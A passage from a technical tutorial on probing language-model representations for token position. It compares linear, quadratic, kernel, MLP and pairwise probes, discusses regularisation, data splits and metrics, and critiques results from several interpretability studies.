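Labels that nearly coincide can cause the opposite error, where a probe seems to have found one kind of position but has found another. Words often consist of several tokens, so a model might track which word a token belongs to as well as the token's index. Nanda tested this on GPT-2 Small in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, in an experiment that took a few hours. He gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random English words, each one to three tokens long. He then trained a logistic regression to predict which of the seven words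 a representation came from, using the layer 3 representation of each word's last token.

Nanda didn't record overall accuracy, and it would not have settled the question, because a probe could score well above chance using only the token's absolute position. He chose word lengths of one, two and three tokens equally often, so one can calculate that the best guess of the word from the token's index is right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

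Nanda instead compared tokens at the same absolute position. A token at that position may end the third word in one prompt and the fourth in another. The probe's guesses still leaned clearly towards the correct word, especially for the early words, so it wasn't relying on absolute position alone.

As Nanda notes, the probe in this comparison could be detecting a space at the start of the token rather than reading a word count. A linear probe can do this easily. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token that starts a word usually begins with a space, so a word whose last token begins with a space has only one token. At a fixed absolute position, shorter words imply that more words have come before. Comparing only one-token words at the same position would remove this cue. Nanda suggests balancing the data, for example by training a probe to tell third words from fourth words at position 25 only. His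 result is a good reason to run that experiment, but weak evidence that GPT-2 counts words.

### Rank and place

A more careful design puts two position labels, absolute place and rank, in conflict. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on models that take both images and text. The images show three coloured squares in a row, and the probe has to predict whether a square is the left, middle or right one. The row sits further left in one layout than in the other. The rightmost square of the left layout occupies exactly the same place as the leftmost square of the right layout, so these two squares share an absolute place but differ in rank.

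Linear probes fitted on the left layout scored close to 100% on that layout in nearly every layer of the vision encoders, the parts of the models that process the image. On the right layout, they scored 0% to 10% for Gemma 3 and 17% to 60% for Qwen2-VL, with chance at 33%. A probe without any information would be right a third of the time, so scores far below chance indicate that the probes had learned locations in the image, which changed between the layouts. Gemma's low scores on the right layout therefore don't show that it lacks a linear code for rank.

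When the researchers fitted one probe on both layouts together, it scored between 94.7% and 99.9% from layer 10 onwards. The right baseline for these scores is 83.3% rather than chance, because a probe could reach that using absolute place alone. Absolute place determines the rank of four of the six squares, and guessing would be right half the time for the two that share a place. Absolute place can therefore explain Gemma's score of 80.8% before any attention layer and Qwen's 81.3% at layer 5, but the scores from layer 10 onwards require information about rank.

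Even these scores don't establish a separate code for rank, because with only two layouts a probe can get every answer right by adding a signal for the layout to a signal for the place. Testing the probe on a third layout, not used in fitting, would be stricter. The equivalent in text is to fit a probe on lists that follow a short introduction and test it on lists that follow longer introductions of several lengths.

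### Fitting the probe

After choosing the label, the researcher chooses between regression, classification and ranking. Regression fits a direction along which position increases evenly. A ranking probe fits a direction that puts the tokens in the right order, even if the gaps between them are uneven. A classifier gives every position or bin its own weights, so it can read some codes that the other two cannot, such as the two circles that encode 77 positions.

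A classifier with $K$ classes reads at most $K-1$ directions of the representation. The softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Adding the same vector $u$ to the weights of every class raises every score by $u^\top h$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. One can therefore subtract the last class's weights from all the others and keep the same classifier:

$$\hat y_q \propto \exp\big((w_q-w_K)^\top h + b_q-b_K\big), \qquad q=1,\dots,K.$$

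For $q=K$ the exponent is zero, which leaves $K-1$ weight vectors. The representation affects the prediction only through its components along them.

A probe that separates early tokens from late ones reads a single direction, like a regression, while a probe with sixteen bins can read fifteen directions. Using more bins makes the task harder but also makes the probe more flexible, so scores for different numbers of bins are difficult to compare, even after correcting for chance.

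The limit also explains why a probe can succeed on representations that vary in few directions. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, gave models 35 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. A linear probe predicted which of eleven possible positions the requested pair occupied from the representation of the last prompt token. They compared Mamba2, a recurrent model, with a version that also has attention layers. In both models, a measure of how many directions the token vectors occupy fell to 10% to 12% of its peak by the final layer. The probe still scored 90.8% on the final layer of the model with attention and 55.1% on Mamba2. Ten directions are enough to separate eleven positions, and the remaining directions don't affect the probe.

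Before fitting, it is usual to standardise each entry of the representation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data only. For an ordinary linear regression with enough data this makes no difference, because the weights can absorb any rescaling. It matters once the fit includes a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, which minimises

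$$\sum_n \big(p_n - w^\top h_n - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

If the entries are not standardised, an entry with small values needs large weights to affect the prediction, and the penalty shrinks those weights whether or not the entry encodes position.

Some penalty is usually necessary. *Shifting Mechanisms* trained probes to sort vectors of 1,280 entries into 20 classes, so each probe had 24,339 free parameters, after removing the redundant class, and only 20,000 training vectors. But a strong penalty favours codes that account for much of the variance. Along a direction in which the training vectors have a sum of squares $S$, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight by $S/(S+\lambda)$. It can therefore miss position in a direction where the vectors vary little, even if an unpenalised regression with enough data would find it. The researcher should choose $\lambda$ on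 validation data and try values across several orders of magnitude before reporting a failure.

Training and test data should be split by document rather than by token. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a probe trained on tokens 100 and 102 of a text can place token 101 by its resemblance to them. Splitting by document doesn't solve the separate problem of words that favour certain positions. Li and colleagues randomly split pairs of representations and board squares, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. This probably doesn't explain their MLP's success, since the same split gave error rates above 25% on the random network. Hoang and colleagues kept related examples together and used 70% of the groups for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

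They also probed every layer. Across 21 models and two tasks, accuracy always peaked before the final layer, and in 35 of the 42 cases it peaked between one third and two thirds of the way through the network. For GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, the probe located the requested pair 89.7% of the time at layer 12 of 24 and 62.1% of the time at the last layer. On the other task, finding which of seven possible positions held the document with the answer, its accuracy fell from 65.0% at layer 9 to 29.3% at the last layer, where chance was 14.3%.

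Using the same test data to choose the best of many layers and to report its score inflates that score. If 24 layers had equal true accuracy and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest-scoring layer would appear about two points more accurate than it is. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids this bias.

### Measuring order

$R^2$ mixes two questions: whether the predictions are in the right order and whether they have the right spacing and scale. Kendall's $\tau$ measures only order. Among all pairs of tokens it counts the $C$ pairs that the predictions put in the right order and the $D$ pairs they put in the wrong order. For $N$ tokens without ties,

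$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

It is 1 for perfect order, 0 on average for random order and −1 for complete reversal. Pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The two measures can differ widely. The regression on $1/t$ that had an $R^2$ of 0.056 ranks all positions correctly, so its $\tau$ is 1. With a perfectly linear code, a ridge penalty that shrinks the weight to a tenth of its unpenalized value moves every prediction close to the mean and lowers $R^2$ to 0.19, but $\tau$ remains 1. A low $R^2$ with a high $\tau$ is therefore a reason to try a different curve or a smaller penalty.

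Both $R^2$ and $\tau$ can be high even when local order is poor. Predictions over 1,024 positions with independent normal errors of 5 tokens have an $R^2$ of 0.9997 and a $\tau$ of about 0.99, yet they put neighbouring tokens in the right order only 56% of the time. Most pairs in a long text are far apart and easy to order. A study of whether a model can tell adjacent tokens apart should therefore report the share of correctly ordered pairs for each distance between tokens.

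### Two linear baselines

*Shifting Mechanisms* clearly specifies a linear classifier for rank in a list. The paper compares three versions of a model with 665 million parameters. The first uses RoPE and attention to the whole preceding text in every layer. The second alternates these layers with local ones, in which a token attends only to a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same alternation but uses RoPE only in the local layers. The paper fits the rank probe on standardised entries with a penalty on large weights. As a control, it fits a second probe that predicts the object paired with each box.

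| Model | Rank, trained at 16K tokens | Rank, extended to 32K | Object, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in all layers | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| Local and global layers, RoPE in both | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Local and global layers, RoPE in local only | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% |

Chance accuracy is 5% for rank and about 1.2% for the object. The standard deviation across the eight repeats never exceeded 0.3 points, so the differences in rank accuracy are not sampling noise. The control makes it unlikely that the third model's representations are harder to probe in general. Rank is less linearly accessible at layer 15 when the global layers lack RoPE.

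The paper also describes the representation of position as degraded, but one linear probe at one layer can't show that. The third model might store rank in a curved form or make it accessible at another layer. Reporting $\tau$ or the mean absolute error would have shown how far off the wrong answers were. Probe accuracy also doesn't closely follow how much the models rely on position. When the researchers swapped representations between prompts, the ratio of answers that followed position to answers that followed content was 0.30 for the first model, 0.40 for the second and 0.14 for the third. The second model relied on position more than the first, although its probe score was lower.

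Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, studied order over much longer texts, using a linear probe that needed almost no fitting to known positions. They gave two Llama 3.1 models texts of about 100,000 tokens and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. For each attention head, they averaged the value vectors, which are the vectors that attention mixes, over each passage. The probe's direction was the first principal component of these averages on a sequence of 60,000 random nouns. They used the known positions only to decide which end of the direction counted as late.

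They then kept the direction fixed and measured $\tau$ on a parliamentary transcript and four versions of a detective novel with its sentences shuffled in blocks of four. Reversed orderings of the new texts received negative scores. Some heads ordered the passages well, with the highest scores at layers 2 and 8 of the smaller model and layer 14 of the larger one. Since random nouns have no plot or topic, the direction can't depend on the content of a particular story. Ridge regression with a penalty of 100,000 gave much the same results.

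The probe is so restricted that its success is strong evidence that order is linearly accessible. Failure would have been only weak evidence against this, since position need not lie along the direction of greatest variance. Averaging over 50 words also removes much of the variation between individual tokens, so the result doesn't show that a probe could order neighbouring words. Pink and colleagues also tested whether the models use the direction, by removing it from the output of a single head while the model processed the two passages again. Accuracy on the ordering task dropped by 10% to 15%, to near chance.

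## Fitting a nonlinear probe and what it recovers

A nonlinear probe can recover positions that the representations contain but that weighted sums can't extract. But more flexible probes have more parameters to fit, so they need more data and can fail without enough of it.

### Quadratic probes

The smallest step beyond linear regression adds the squares of the entries and the products of every pair:

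$$\hat p = h^\top A h + w^\top h + b.$$

Adding squares and pairwise products of the entries to a linear probe raises the number of coefficients from 769 to 296,065 for a representation with 768 entries. The probe can then read a position that is the product of two stored quantities, such as a token's index when the network stores the fractional position and the length of the text.

A quadratic probe can also form the squared length of a vector, which carries the position when representations shrink towards the origin. Whether it then succeeds depends on the kind of output. For averages of $t$ random vectors, a regression on the squared length had an $R^2$ of only 0.056, because the squared length falls as $1/t$. A softmax classifier doesn't have this problem. If the entries are normally distributed with variance $s^2/t$, the log-likelihood of position $t$ is, up to a constant,

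$$\frac{d}{2}\log t - \frac{t}{2s^2}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

This is linear in the squared length, so if all positions are equally common, the best possible probe is a classifier with weight $-t/(2s^2)$ and constant $\tfrac{d}{2}\log t$ for each position $t$.

Quadratic features help much less with circular codes. For the two circles with periods of 7 and 11 tokens, they raise the $R^2$ of a regression from 0.018 to 0.064. Multiplying sines and cosines produces waves at the sums and differences of their frequencies, and most of these waves are still fast. A wave that turns only once over the 77 positions first appears among products of five entries:

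$$\cos\left(2\cdot\frac{2\pi p}{7} - 3\cdot\frac{2\pi p}{11}\right) = \cos\frac{2\pi p}{77}.$$

Together with the matching sine, it has an $R^2$ of 0.61. If the four relevant entries are already known, a fifth-degree polynomial in them has 126 coefficients; a polynomial of the same degree in all 768 entries has about 2.3 trillion. A linear classifier with 385 parameters reads the same code without error, so classification is the better remedy here.

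A low-rank quadratic probe is much cheaper than a full one. It multiplies a few pairs of weighted sums:

$$\hat p = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r^\top h + a_r)(v_r^\top h + c_r) + w^\top h + b.$$

A probe with one pair has about 2,300 parameters when the vector has 768 entries. It can read a product of two stored quantities but not a quantity encoded in the vector's length, which requires measuring the spread along many directions. Estimating the spread from $R$ directions gives a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/R}$, which is 141% for one direction, 20% for fifty and 5.1% for all 768.

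Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show how much using fewer parameters can help. Their probes had to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of two properties, one for each word. The inputs were 60 scores from simpler linear probes on three small Pythia language models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76 for the linear probe, 0.82 to 0.87 for the full quadratic probe and 0.90 to 0.96 for the rank-one probe. The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-one probe because it overfitted, matching its training data almost perfectly. The task favours the rank-one probe, since the answer is a product by construction.

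### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor also offer a principle for choosing among nonlinear probes. Suppose two networks produce the same output scores for every input. In each network the scores are a matrix times the final representation:

$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x).$$

If the representations span the whole space and both matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map turns one network's representations into the other's. If the output step also adds constants, the map may include a shift. Any affine change of coordinates, $h' = Bh + t$ with $B$ invertible, is therefore compatible with the same behaviour. A claim that position is accessible should not depend on which of these coordinates the network has. A family of probes meets this requirement if, whenever it contains $f(h)$, it also contains $f(Bh+t)$.

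Their second requirement is that the probe be shallow, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families with both properties consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one. Two examples show informally why so few families qualify. A family that contains $\sin x$ must also contain $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, and no finite list can generate all of these. A family that contains the square of one entry must also contain the square of the sum of two entries, and therefore their product.

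Squaring individual entries without also multiplying different entries together is therefore a poor design, because the result depends on the coordinates. In one experiment, Lee and Kondor kept only the fifty most useful products for a quadratic regression. After a change of coordinates, a probe with the same fifty products had an $R^2$ of −18.3, whereas they could rewrite the full quadratic probe for the new coordinates without loss. The length of a vector has the same weakness, because an affine change turns the squared length into a different quadratic function, which a full quadratic probe can still express.

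The principle is less restrictive in practice than the theorem suggests. The argument is a good reason to avoid hand-picked features but a weak one to avoid MLPs. As Lee and Kondor acknowledge, the symmetry is exact only at the final layer, while probes often find position most easily in the middle of the network. An MLP can also absorb an affine change of coordinates into the weights and biases of its first layer, so the theorem doesn't show that MLPs depend on coordinates. MLPs fall outside the theorem only because the sum of two networks with 256 hidden units generally needs 512, so such networks don't form a family of weighted sums. A penalty on large weights, however, makes even a linear probe depend on the coordinates.

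### Kernels and multilayer perceptrons

A kernel probe predicts position from the similarity of a representation to the training vectors $h_n$:

$$\hat p = b + \sum_n \alpha_n\,k(h,h_n), \qquad k(h,h') = e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}.$$

The Gaussian kernel shown here can fit any smooth code if the training vectors cover it densely. Dense coverage is realistic for a curve in a few dimensions. In full representations, the distance between two vectors mostly reflects their words, so tokens at similar positions are not necessarily neighbours. The fit also compares every training vector with every other one, which means 400 million similarities for 20,000 vectors.

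An MLP with one hidden layer adds up many simple functions, each bending once along a direction the probe learns. With enough units, the sum can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region, so in principle an MLP can read circular and bent codes as well as codes in the spread. An MLP with 768 input entries, 256 hidden units and one output has 197,121 parameters. Unlike linear or quadratic regression, an MLP can reach different solutions from different starting weights, so the researcher should repeat the fit several times.

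A second hidden layer is useful when reading the position takes two steps. For example, if position is encoded in a vector's length, the first layer can approximate the squares of its components, and the second can convert their sum into a position. Adding a second layer of 128 units to the MLP above brings it to 229,889 parameters, most of them in the first layer. Reducing the representations to their leading principal components makes that layer smaller, but it can discard positional information if the representations vary much less with position than with the words.

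### Fitting a curve

Another option is to bend the target and leave the probe linear. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets a linear probe predict whichever smooth function of a quantity is easiest to predict. Applied to position, the method looks for a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \big(f(p_n) - w^\top h_n - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(p)^2\,dp.$$

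The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, which prevents it from being constant. The last term penalises sharp bends. The method then looks for the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For fixed penalties, all the functions come from a single eigenvalue problem, so the fit doesn't depend on a starting point. Regressing the representations on each function $f_k$ gives a direction $u_k$, and the fitted curve is

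$$\hat\phi(p) = \sum_k u_k f_k(p).$$

For the two circles, this method would find the four waves with periods of 7 and 11 tokens, each with an $R^2$ of 1, provided the penalty on bends is light enough. That would show the shape of the code as well as its existence. It would find the reciprocal for the code that stores $1/t$. It can't find a code that stores position in the spread of the representations, or one whose directions cancel across words, because in both cases the average representation is the same at every position. A linear classifier with one class per position would therefore detect any code this method can, but this method, unlike the classifier, pools data from neighbouring positions.

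Modell tested the method on dates and places, not on token positions. The language model Llama 2-7b processed the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, and the probe used the representation of each name's last token. The function of release year that the probe predicted best was almost exactly the year itself, so ordinary regression had already found the main direction. The method also found functions that, after a rotation, roughly picked out single decades, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.44 on new works. Adding points from the fitted curve to the model's representations shifted its answers about release years towards the chosen year, most strongly at layers 8 and 14 of 32.

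Modell estimates that the method may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. The method also assumes that the rest of a representation's content is independent of the target. This assumption fails in text when certain words tend to appear at certain positions, such as greetings at the start of a letter.

### A gap that grows with the input

Arthanari and colleagues directly compare linear and nonlinear probes for position. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to detect grammatical links in English web text, then froze it. The LSTM consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. A token's forward state therefore depends only on that token and those before it, and its backward state only on that token and those after it. The probes were trained to predict which tenth of the sentence a token was in. The nonlinear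 probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Input to the probe | Entries | MLP | Linear | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward state | 128 | 33.1% | 31.0% | 2.1 |
| Backward state | 128 | 33.1% | 29.8% | 3.3 |
| Both states | 256 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 7.6 |
| Both states and a sinusoidal code | 320 | 66.8% | 51.4% | 15.4 |

The scores are averages over three runs. All of them are clearly above the 13.7% baseline from always choosing the most common tenth, so the recurrent states contain positional information even though the LSTM received no positional encoding.

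The label explains much of the pattern. A token with $i$ tokens before it and $r$ after it has the fractional position $i/(i+r)$. The forward state can contain $i$, but its only information about $r$ is what the opening words suggest about the length of the sentence. The backward state can contain $r$ but not $i$. A probe on either state alone therefore lacks one of the two counts, and making it nonlinear adds little.

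With both states, the probe can combine the two counts. A linear probe could find every tenth if the states stored both counts along straight lines, because each boundary between tenths is a linear equation in the counts. For example, the third and fourth tenths meet where $0.7i = 0.3r$. The 7.6-point gap suggests that the states don't store the counts this way. A likely reason is that each entry of an LSTM state must stay between −1 and 1, so the stored value may change less as the count grows.

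The sinusoidal code then provides the exact value of $i$. Arthanari and colleagues attribute the 15.4-point gap partly to this code, because they consider sorting its values into bins inherently nonlinear. This can't be the whole explanation, because the code's slowest waves are almost straight over the length of a sentence, so a linear classifier could sort tokens by index. Sorting them into tenths is harder because the same index falls in different tenths depending on the sentence's length. Counting from 0, the token at index 5 is in the sixth tenth of an 11-token sentence but the third tenth of a 21-token one. A linear probe can only add its evidence about $i$ to its evidence about $r$, whereas an MLP can apply different cut-offs to sentences of different lengths.

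Sentence length also limits the MLP, which still has to estimate $r$ from the backward state. In a 21-token sentence, the token at index 18 is just inside the last tenth, but in a 22-token sentence it would be in the ninth. The score of 66.8% is therefore a poor measure of how precisely the network encodes the index. Separate probes for $i$ and $r$ would measure that better. A probe on the sinusoidal code alone would also help show how much the LSTM's states contribute to the 66.8%.

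Arthanari and colleagues also trained the MLP to predict the fractional position as a number. Its average error was 0.144 of the sentence with both states and 0.135 with the sinusoidal code added, compared with 0.272 for always guessing the median. These errors are surprisingly large given how well the classifier did. Guessing the midpoint of the correct tenth misses by only about 0.025 on average. The classifier chose the wrong tenth a third of the time, and those guesses would have to miss by an average of 0.36 for it to do as badly as the regression. The regression was therefore probably a poor fit, and an MLP's score can depend as much on the training objective as on the representations.

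### Position across the layers of a language model

Haviv and colleagues (2022) trained a separate two-layer ReLU probe on each layer's output to predict which of 1,024 positions a token held. Each probe trained for 10,000 steps on 64,000 tokens per step, or 640 million representations in total. They compared a NoPE model to one with learned position vectors and one with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

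At the start of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it predicted positions more accurately than the probe on the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as the probe on the model with learned vectors. In the last layers, the probes were much less accurate on all the models.

All these curves come from the same kind of probe, so they are good evidence of how the models differ in the information about absolute position that such a probe can recover. They don't show which model handles word order best. The ALiBi model had the lowest perplexity of the three, 12.51 compared with 13.10 for the NoPE model, although its representations revealed less about absolute position in most layers. Storing absolute positions may be of little use to a model that receives distances directly.

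Haviv and colleagues report no comparison with a linear probe, so we can't tell whether the improvement across the first four layers comes from new positional information or from a change in its form that makes it easier for the MLP to read. A linear classifier on these 2,048-entry representations would have about 2.1 million parameters, which is few for 640 million examples, so it would be easy to add one when repeating the experiment.

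### When a nonlinear probe adds little

When a linear and a nonlinear probe have nearly equal, high scores, that is good evidence that position is linearly accessible. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) gives an example from LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how a simple simulated world will change. The probes predicted the location of a moving agent in a two-room arena, not a token's position. Fitted on 80% of 4,000 images and tested on the other 20%, ridge regression on the 192-entry representations had an $R^2$ of 0.9977 and a two-layer MLP had 0.9994. The MLP still cut the typical error by about half, from 4.8% to 2.4% of the location's standard deviation. The representation of location therefore seems to be slightly nonlinear, but the linear probe would be accurate enough for most purposes.

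In the training logs for one of Singh's encoders, the linear scores are only 0.93 to 0.95, but a later test of the same encoder gave 0.9971. Singh attributes the difference to the much smaller samples used during training, which caused the ridge penalty to shrink the weights too much. A repair to a normalisation layer between the two measurements may also have contributed. Comparing a linear score from a small sample with an MLP score from a large one can therefore exaggerate the gap between the probes and make the code appear nonlinear. Both probes should be trained on the same vectors, with the penalty chosen separately for each.

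*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) also found no gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Both kinds of probe identified relations such as "above" and "left of" in short sentences almost perfectly from the representations of a Llama 3.2 model. A linear probe is therefore enough for that task, but this doesn't show that the representations form a straight line or a flat map.

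Two low scores are harder to interpret. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, probed the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their probes used the vector of the token that marks the end of the caption, which should summarise the whole text. They trained the probes to name the spatial relation in a caption, such as "on", then tested them on captions where only the relation had changed, for instance to "beneath". Their score is the accuracy on the new relation minus the chance level of 1/16.

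At layer 2, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 0.214, compared with 0.045 for the linear probe. This advantage had disappeared by layer 10, and at the last layer the linear probe scored 0.066 and the MLP 0.086, a difference of about five of the 242 test captions. Garg and Shani conclude that the relation is mostly lost from the final vector, though they don't rule out that it remains there in a nonlinear form. A linear probe could still recover the relation from the vectors of the relation word itself, scoring 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938.

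The MLP's low score at the last layer is weak evidence on its own, because the probe had only 1,196 training captions. On simple word counts, which contain the relation word, logistic regression scored 0.359 and the MLP only 0.218. An MLP of this size can closely approximate a logistic regression, so its lower score must come from poor fitting rather than missing information. The comparison across layers is more convincing, because the same MLP, trained on the same number of captions, recovered much more at layer 2 than at layer 12. The relation therefore became harder to read with depth.

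One way to reduce such fitting failures is to add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, initialize that path with the fitted linear probe, and set the hidden layers' output to zero at the start. Training then begins at the linear probe's score, and validation data can show when further training stops helping.

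## Fitting a pairwise probe and what it recovers

Some positional information exists only between tokens. Suppose a researcher takes 20-token sentences from the middle of longer texts and wants to predict each token's place $i$ in its sentence, from 1 to 20. The number of tokens before the sentence, $o$, is equally likely to be any of the 493 values from 0 to 492. The network stores only the token's index in the whole text, $s = i + o$. A linear regression of $i$ on $s$ then has

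$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(i)}{\mathrm{Var}(i)+\mathrm{Var}(o)} = \frac{33.25}{33.25+20{,}254} \approx 0.002.$$

A nonlinear probe can't do much better. When $s$ lies between 20 and 493, all 20 places are equally likely, so the best guess is always 10.5. Only the 4% of tokens outside that range allow a better guess, so the highest possible $R^2$ is 0.02.

With two tokens from the same sentence, the unknown offset cancels:

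$$s_i - s_j = (i+o)-(j+o) = i-j.$$

The sign of the difference always gives the order of the two tokens, and its size gives the distance between them. If one of the tokens is always the first in the sentence, the difference also gives the other token's position.

An offset this simple can also be handled without a pairwise probe. Subtracting the sentence's average vector from each token's vector leaves $i - 10.5$, from which an ordinary regression predicts the token's place with an $R^2$ of 1.

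### Linear probes on two vectors

With separate weights for the two vectors, a linear pairwise probe computes the score

$$f(h_i,h_j) = a^\top h_i + c^\top h_j + b,$$

where a positive value means that one particular token of the two comes first. A probe for relative order should be antisymmetric, meaning that $f$ changes sign when the two vectors swap places. With $u=(a-c)/2$ and $v=(a+c)/2$, the same probe is

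$$f(h_i,h_j) = u^\top(h_i-h_j) + v^\top(h_i+h_j) + b.$$

Swapping the vectors reverses the first term and leaves the other two unchanged. If $f$ always changes sign, those two must add up to zero for every pair, so

$$f(h_i,h_j) = u^\top h_i - u^\top h_j.$$

An antisymmetric linear probe therefore gives each token a single linear score and ranks the tokens by it.

Logistic regression leads to this form if the training data contain every pair in both orders. Replacing the weights $(a, c, b)$ with $(-c, -a, -b)$ then does not change the total loss. Because the loss is convex, the average of the two solutions, $(u, -u, 0)$, is at least as good as either. The researcher can therefore fit a logistic regression without a constant to $h_i - h_j$, which halves the number of weights.

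A linear pairwise probe can succeed where a single-token regression fails because the probe compares tokens within a sentence. However, it still works only if the representations advance along some direction as position increases.

The same algebra explains why unsigned distance, $|i-j|$, is a bad target for this probe. Swapping the tokens doesn't change the distance, so only the terms $v^\top(h_i+h_j)+b$ can help predict it. If the network stores position along a straight line, that sum gives the midpoint of the pair, which is uncorrelated with the distance, so the $R^2$ is 0.

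Richer vectors help only a little. For two independent positions spread evenly over a long text, measured in units of the text's length, the distance $|i-j|$ has variance 1/18. The best function of each position contributes a variance of 1/180, so adding the two functions explains 1/90, an $R^2$ of 0.2. By contrast, a linear probe that recovers both positions can also recover the signed distance, $i-j$, by subtracting them.

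### Wang and Chen's experiment on position vectors

Wang and Chen ran into this problem in 2020, in one of the first studies of what learned position vectors contain. They used the first 512 position vectors of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), along with sinusoidal vectors. After predicting absolute position with linear regression, they tried to predict the distance between two positions, but found this too hard and suggested that the relation between positions might not be completely linear. If their regression took the two vectors concatenated and predicted unsigned distance, as their formula suggests, it would have failed even if the vectors encoded position perfectly linearly.

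They then fitted a logistic regression to predict relative order. The last column of the table gives the order errors expected from ranking positions by the first regression's predictions. That calculation assumes independent, normally distributed errors of the reported average size.

| Position vectors | Average error, absolute position | Order errors, logistic regression | Order errors expected from ranking |
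|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% | about 9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% | about 1.6% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% | about 0.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% | 0% |

The logistic regression did worse than the expected ranking in all four cases, so its error rates probably reflect how it was fitted more than what the vectors encode. They are therefore weak evidence for Wang and Chen's conclusion that GPT-2's vectors capture order better than sinusoidal ones.

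The absolute errors are also hard to interpret, because with five-fold cross-validation each regression had about 410 training vectors and 769 parameters. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and the test error depends on which one the software returns. Still, an average error of 34 is much better than the 128 from always guessing the middle, although Wang and Chen conclude that BERT's vectors hardly represent absolute position. They also report that MLPs and support vector machines overfitted and did worse than linear regression, but with so few vectors this doesn't show that position is encoded linearly.

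BERT's error may also vary by position. Its designers trained it first on sequences of 128 tokens and later on sequences of 512. Wang and Chen found a visible break at position 128 in the similarities between its position vectors. Separate scores for positions before and after the break would be more informative than one average.

### Bilinear probes and attention

A bilinear probe multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other:

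$$f(h_i,h_j) = h_i^\top M h_j.$$

It can read order from a circular code, which a linear pairwise probe cannot do reliably. Let the representation at position $p$ be $(\cos\theta p, \sin\theta p)$. Then

$$h_i^\top\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}h_j = \sin\theta i\cos\theta j-\cos\theta i\sin\theta j = \sin\theta(i-j).$$

The result depends only on the signed distance between the tokens, so a given distance produces the same result anywhere in the text. With one turn every 11 tokens, the sign of the result gives the correct order for tokens up to five places apart and the wrong order for those six to ten places apart. A linear pairwise probe would rank all tokens by a single wave, which rises for half of each turn and falls for the other half.

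The matrix above is antisymmetric ($M^\top=-M$), so the probe's output changes sign when the tokens swap places. A symmetric matrix gives the same output for both orders. The identity matrix, for example, gives $\cos\theta(i-j)$, which can help the probe estimate distance but not order.

For representations with 768 entries, an antisymmetric matrix has 294,528 free weights. A low-rank probe needs fewer, because it first projects each vector to a smaller number of entries:

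$$f(h_i,h_j) = (Qh_i)^\top(Kh_j).$$

With 64 rows in each of $Q$ and $K$, this probe has 98,304 weights. It also has the same form as the query-key product in attention. An attention head computes

$$\frac{(W_Qh_i)^\top(W_Kh_j)}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j}{\sqrt{k}}$$

before the softmax, where $k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Whatever a rank-64 bilinear probe finds, a head with 64-entry queries and keys could therefore also compute.

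The match is closest if the probe uses the vectors that the head receives, which in most current models are the ones after layer normalisation. RoPE changes the comparison because it lets a head respond to distance even if the representations contain no information about position. In any model, the probe shows only what a head could compute, whether or not any head does so.

### Learned distances

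To measure how far apart two tokens are, a probe can learn a distance between their representations. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced such a probe for grammar. It predicts the number of links between two words in the sentence's syntactic tree. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the formula,

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j),$$

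where $B$ is a fitted matrix. Training minimises the gap between this squared distance and the true tree distance. The post explains that squaring worked considerably better in practice. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, but not for their baselines.

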